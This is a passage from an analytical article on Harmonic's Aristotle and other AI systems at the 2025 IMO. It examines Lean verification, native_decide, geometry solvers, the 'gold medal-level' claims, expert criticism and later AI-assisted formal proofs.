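Myers had argued in Meiburg's thread that a geometry solution is informal if it uses a "semi-formal" language and takes information from a diagram, and he gave AlphaGeometry's 2024 solution as an example. A geometric argument may depend on the order of points along a line or the direction of an angle. A program can read these facts from one diagram, but a complete proof has to establish them for every diagram that fits the problem. The same objection seems to apply to Yuclid, which also relies on a numerical diagram. The solution may still be right, but Lean's kernel does not guarantee that it is.

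Harmonic's later descriptions are inconsistent. *Aristotle* calls geometry solutions "machine-verified", which is accurate if it means that a program checks the deductions. But the paper also says that the system produced a "formally verified solution" to every problem except the last, and its bibliography describes Harmonic's GitHub repository as containing Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1 to 5. Harmonic did not explain how Yuclid's solution could have become a Lean proof.

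For Problem 2, ByteDance also used a separate geometry system, which found and checked a proof in two seconds. The company published that proof as a PDF and its proofs of Problems 1 and 3 as Lean files.

### Checking the files

Lean users normally check a project by running `lake build` in its main folder. Mehta found that in Harmonic's repository this command checked none of the solutions, because the project's main file did not include them. Someone who ran it and saw no errors could wrongly conclude that Lean had accepted the proofs. GitHub's automatic check of the repository was also failing, for reasons Dvořák couldn't identify. But everything built successfully on his own computer, so the faults were in the packaging, not the proofs.

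The company Axiom Math later made checking easier when it released Lean proofs for the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Its instructions include one command that verifies all twelve solutions in turn.

### Later views of native_decide

Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`. In *About native_decide* (Moreira-Rosa, 2025), Lean users recommended `decide +kernel` instead, which gives the calculation directly to the kernel and produces a proof that independent checkers can also verify. `decide +kernel` would not have helped with most of Aristotle's calculations, because the kernel gets stuck on them.

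Lawrence Wu of Harmonic wrote in Kudryashov's thread in December 2025 that people often asked the company to replace `native_decide` in Aristotle's output. Meiburg suggested a workaround that makes Lean treat `native_decide` as `decide +kernel`, but warned that this might make Aristotle worse at finding proofs. In GasStationManager's thread that month, Morrison urged AI developers to disable `native_decide` by default.

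Others hoped to make it trustworthy. In the same discussion, Mirek Olšák argued that Lean should eventually have a version that runs only trusted functions, because the kernel will never match the speed of compiled code. Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent checker for Lean proofs, had suggested something similar in *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), two months before the IMO. He called the existing compiler "unsound by design" because it lets users replace a function with code that behaves differently.

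Lean's developers have since made the command's use easier to trace. Lean now creates a separate axiom for each compiled calculation, and a user can click on the axiom's name to find the line that produced it (Breitner, 2026). With this change, `#print axioms` would list the eleven calculations in Aristotle's second proof of Problem 4 separately.

A bug found in 2026 showed why the extra trust matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that Lean's logic and its compiled code disagreed about a function that extracts part of a text. For certain inputs, the result was empty according to the logic, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. The security company used `native_decide` to turn this contradiction into a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, `#print axioms` revealed the extra axiom, and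 Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Aristotle's calculations involve numbers and sorting, not text, so this bug does not affect them.

The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, now groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends a tool called `comparator` for both. The tool checks that the theorem exactly matches a trusted statement, and it can run the proof through several independently written kernels. Harmonic's July 2025 files would probably fail these checks as published, because some proofs use `native_decide` and the theorems in the solution files differ from those in the statement files.

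## What "gold medal-level" meant, and how the press and experts reacted

Harmonic's label "gold medal-level" is based on five complete solutions worth 7 points each, for a total of 35, which was exactly the 2025 gold cutoff. With one point less, Aristotle would have been at silver level.

Only students can win IMO medals, so a company that reports gold is comparing only its system's points with theirs. Google DeepMind wrote that its system had "officially" reached the gold-medal standard, while Harmonic changed "gold medal-level" to "gold-medal-equivalent" in its technical report, *Aristotle*. The IMO had no published rules for AI entries, so each company decided how long its system could run and what help it could have. Google DeepMind, for instance, gave its Gemini model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching IMO problems.

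The gold cutoff changes from year to year, and Myers wrote in Meiburg's thread that such thresholds are "rather arbitrary in scientific terms".

### Who checked the solutions

IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI relied on former Olympiad medallists to review its proofs, according to MWN Lifestyle. Harmonic relied on Lean for four problems and on its geometry solver for Problem 2.

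There is no direct public evidence that Harmonic also submitted its solutions to IMO graders. Neither its post nor its press release of 28 July mentions graders or an official score. Some indirect evidence that it did comes from Harmonic's notice of 21 July, which counted it among the companies taking part, and from a GDN Online report that IMO judges had certified the results of companies that cooperated, such as Google. But Harmonic didn't announce a certified score of 35, which would have been worth advertising. It could probably have asked for official marks, since ByteDance got them for an entry written mostly in Lean.

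Official marks for Aristotle would not have explained how Harmonic's separate language model found the answers that went into the formal statements. IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the organisation "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including the amount of computing, possible human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Riehl, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, quoted his statement in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an opinion article she wrote for Scientific American the month after the contest. Google DeepMind similarly cautioned at the end of its own announcement that the graders had confirmed its answers were complete and correct but had not examined the system that produced them.

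### The four results compared

| Company | Form of the proofs | Who or what checked them | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | English | Former Olympiad medallists | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 35 points |
| Google DeepMind | English | IMO coordinators | Within the 4.5-hour limit | 35 points |
| ByteDance | Lean, with a separate geometry system for Problem 2 | Lean and the geometry system; the IMO certified the score | Three days, then four more for Problem 1 | 30 points, later five complete solutions |
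| Harmonic | Lean, with a separate geometry solver for Problem 2 | Lean and the geometry solver | Undisclosed | Five complete solutions, no official score |

Harmonic and ByteDance eventually solved the same five problems by similar means, but ByteDance announced a silver medal because it counted only its system's results from the first three days. By then, the system had complete proofs of Problems 2 to 5 and a correct construction for Problem 1, which received 2 of the 7 points. ByteDance Seed reported those 30 points as its score and mentioned that a later search had produced a full proof of Problem 1.

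Even three days is far more time than the students had in their two sessions. ByteDance's system needed three days for each of Problems 3 and 4, and up to a day for Problem 5. The geometry problem is the only one it certainly solved within the time contestants had.

Nobody outside Harmonic can make the same calculation for Aristotle. Riehl asked about the running time on the Lean forum but got no answer. Her article says the systems using Lean "still needed days" but gives no separate figure for Harmonic. The company's notice of 21 July suggests it had some result within five days of the second paper, but didn't say which problems Aristotle had solved by then. If any of the five took longer than three days, Aristotle would have fallen short of gold under ByteDance's way of counting. The running time matters more because Harmonic retrained Aristotle's search model on the problems while Aristotle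 was working on them.

Aristotle was not the first AI system to formally verify all its solutions, a claim The Decoder attributed to Harmonic. ByteDance had published its five solutions five days earlier, with the same mix of Lean proofs and a separate geometry program. Either ByteDance was first, if a geometry program's check counts as formal verification, or neither company had verified all five. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had also produced its IMO solutions in Lean a year before, though for fewer problems.

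It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Harmonic was the first company to announce a gold medal-level result with Lean proofs, because ByteDance had claimed only silver. But that claim depends on Harmonic having had no time limit, or at least not having published one.

### Press coverage

Most of the news coverage came a week before Harmonic's livestream and was about two larger companies, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) presented the results as a race in which OpenAI published first, but only Google had officially entered the olympiad. Ammon News' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* drew the same distinction and reported that AI systems had crossed the gold-medal threshold for the first time. By 28 July, a third company's solving five problems was therefore no longer a milestone in itself.

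The press covered Harmonic's news partly as a product launch. Maxwell Zeff's report for TechCrunch opened with the chatbot app, according to the summary in Techmeme's *Harmonic, an AI math startup co-founded by Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev*. Techmeme's headline identifies the company by its co-founder, who also runs the share-trading firm Robinhood. Harmonic had reason to want attention for the app because it had raised $100 million that month at a valuation of nearly $900 million.

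The Decoder gave more space to verification. It contrasted Harmonic's use of Lean with the other companies' English proofs and repeated the company's phrase "machine-checkable guarantee of correctness". It also quoted Achim telling TechCrunch that, within quantitative reasoning, "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations". This is narrower than the press release's claim that the whole model was "hallucination-free". The article didn't mention the dispute over `native_decide`, or the risk that a user could still get a correct proof of a badly translated question.

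### Riehl's objections

Riehl thought the comparison with students was unfair. AI systems often use a "best-of-*n*" strategy, in which they write several solutions and submit the one they judge strongest. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only the best script, which would probably improve human scores too.

Her objection applies to Aristotle in a different form. Lean checks each attempt, so Aristotle can fail as often as its computing budget allows and still submit only correct proofs. A contestant has no such checker and may lose points for an unnoticed gap. However, Aristotle had to prove every detail in Lean, while a student can skip routine steps that a grader would accept without proof.

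Riehl was much more favourable to the form of Harmonic's proofs. She called formal proofs "uniquely trustworthy" and wrote that she would never trust a language model's proof that she couldn't verify herself. She said every model she had asked made the same subtle mistake about infinite-dimensional categories, a type of abstract structure in her field. With a formal proof, she would only have to understand the terms in the theorem's statement. Harmonic makes a very similar argument. However, Riehl credited the company with formal proofs of all five problems and didn't mention that the geometry solution came from outside Lean.

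She also argued that contest problems are unlike research, where a problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. She quoted Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and recalled being "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there.

### How hard the five problems were

In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, published on 7 August 2025, the research group Epoch AI questioned how much anyone could learn from these problems. The article, which is mainly about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated Problem 1 at 5, Problems 4 and 5 at 15, Problem 2 at 20, Problem 3 at 25 and Problem 6 at 50, a level that Epoch AI described as "brutal". Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

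AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five at the 2025 IMO. In May 2025, Google had reported that an earlier version of Gemini Deep Think solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30 for difficulty. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI concluded that the five solutions were no evidence of a new ability, and that the failure on Problem 6 ruled out only extremely fast progress. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where a new ability would have shown.

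Publicly available models weren't far behind either. The website MathArena tested them on the 2025 problems, and Epoch AI reported that the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved Problem 3 when given four attempts and came fairly close on Problems 4 and 5. But Riehl wrote that none of the models in the same tests produced a completely correct solution. The number of attempts probably explains the difference.

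Epoch AI applied the argument to Harmonic in a footnote, noting that the company couldn't claim to have solved any new IMO problem harder than AlphaProof's hardest. This is a fair limit on what the result showed, but Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people and are a poor guide to difficulty in Lean. Problem 1 has the lowest rating of the six, yet ByteDance's system proved it last, after a week of searching and with 4,000 lines of code. Aristotle's proof of it was also unusually long.

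The English proofs had a milder version of the same problem. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models used paragraphs of algebra to justify removing a line along the side of the triangle, a step Chen explains in one sentence. It attributed this to a lack of spatial intuition. Aristotle's detour through permutations fits that explanation, but it also suits Lean, where pictures don't help.

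Epoch AI credited the two companies with an advance in reliability. Their models each had one submission, with no program to check it, and made no logical errors in five proofs. That praise doesn't apply to Aristotle, because Lean had rejected its faulty attempts.

### Disclosing failures

Myers also asked whether Harmonic would commit to disclosing, if Aristotle ever solved an open problem, all the others it had attempted without success at the same time. AI developers were starting to test their systems on a public collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean. A company that tried hundreds of them and reported only its one success would give a misleading picture of its system.

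Andy Jiang called this "a strange requirement to impose on the companies". He compared it to asking a mathematician, after a talk, about all the questions they had failed to solve, and thought it would mainly make any achievement look less impressive.

Myers replied that Harmonic's stated goal was "mathematical superintelligence", and that to judge whether a company has reached it, mathematicians need to compare the system's success rate with their own or their students'. He also appealed to ordinary scientific practice, saying that publishing only successes creates publication bias and that there was a strong argument that doing so here would be unethical.

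Jiang largely accepted the first point but doubted that the comparison would work for unsolved problems, on which most mathematicians have no successes to count. He said he already assumed that a company had tried its system on every available problem, so one that had attempted only three would benefit from disclosing it. Myers answered that people could compare success rates on different problems if they allowed for difficulty. He added that the choice between using a lot of computing on a few problems and a little on many is part of the experiment, and that companies should report it.

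David Michael Roberts, another forum member, gave a commercial reason. These companies sell a product and sometimes charge by use, so a customer would want to know if a solution takes 100 attempts on the largest computers.

Myers and Roberts had the stronger argument. The mathematician in Jiang's example doesn't sell proofs, and colleagues can judge a person's ability from years of work, whereas the only evidence of a new AI system's ability may be a press release. Achim answered several of Myers's other questions the next day but not this one.

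### What happened next

AI systems have since achieved full marks. In July 2026, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu was among the first AI developers to announce a perfect score at that year's IMO in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that no large language model had done this before under the IMO's "official judging process". Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. The contest has also become a routine test for general-purpose models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes an IMO 2026 evaluation among dozens of others.

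The gap that Riehl and Buzzard had insisted on between contest problems and research has also narrowed very quickly. By October 2026, Buzzard and six colleagues were writing in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". The next month he introduced a guest post on his blog, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), about how mathematicians can use AI to verify their own papers in Lean. Buzzard wrote that he suspected he would not have believed the post if someone had shown it to him in 2024 as a description of life in 2026.

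On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He said in a statement that he had found it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that the proof took months of expert guidance. By contrast, Harmonic did not report any expert involvement in Aristotle's IMO proofs beyond the translation of the problems.

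Mathematicians accepted this proof within a day because Lean had checked it, so nobody had to read it. Harmonic had given the same reason for accepting its own proofs, but this time mathematicians tested the claim far more thoroughly. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He was thinking of a large release of AI-written mathematics by OpenAI. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

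The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that exact statement, as two independent tools confirmed.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

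Harmonic's files from July 2025 had received only informal checks from a few forum members.
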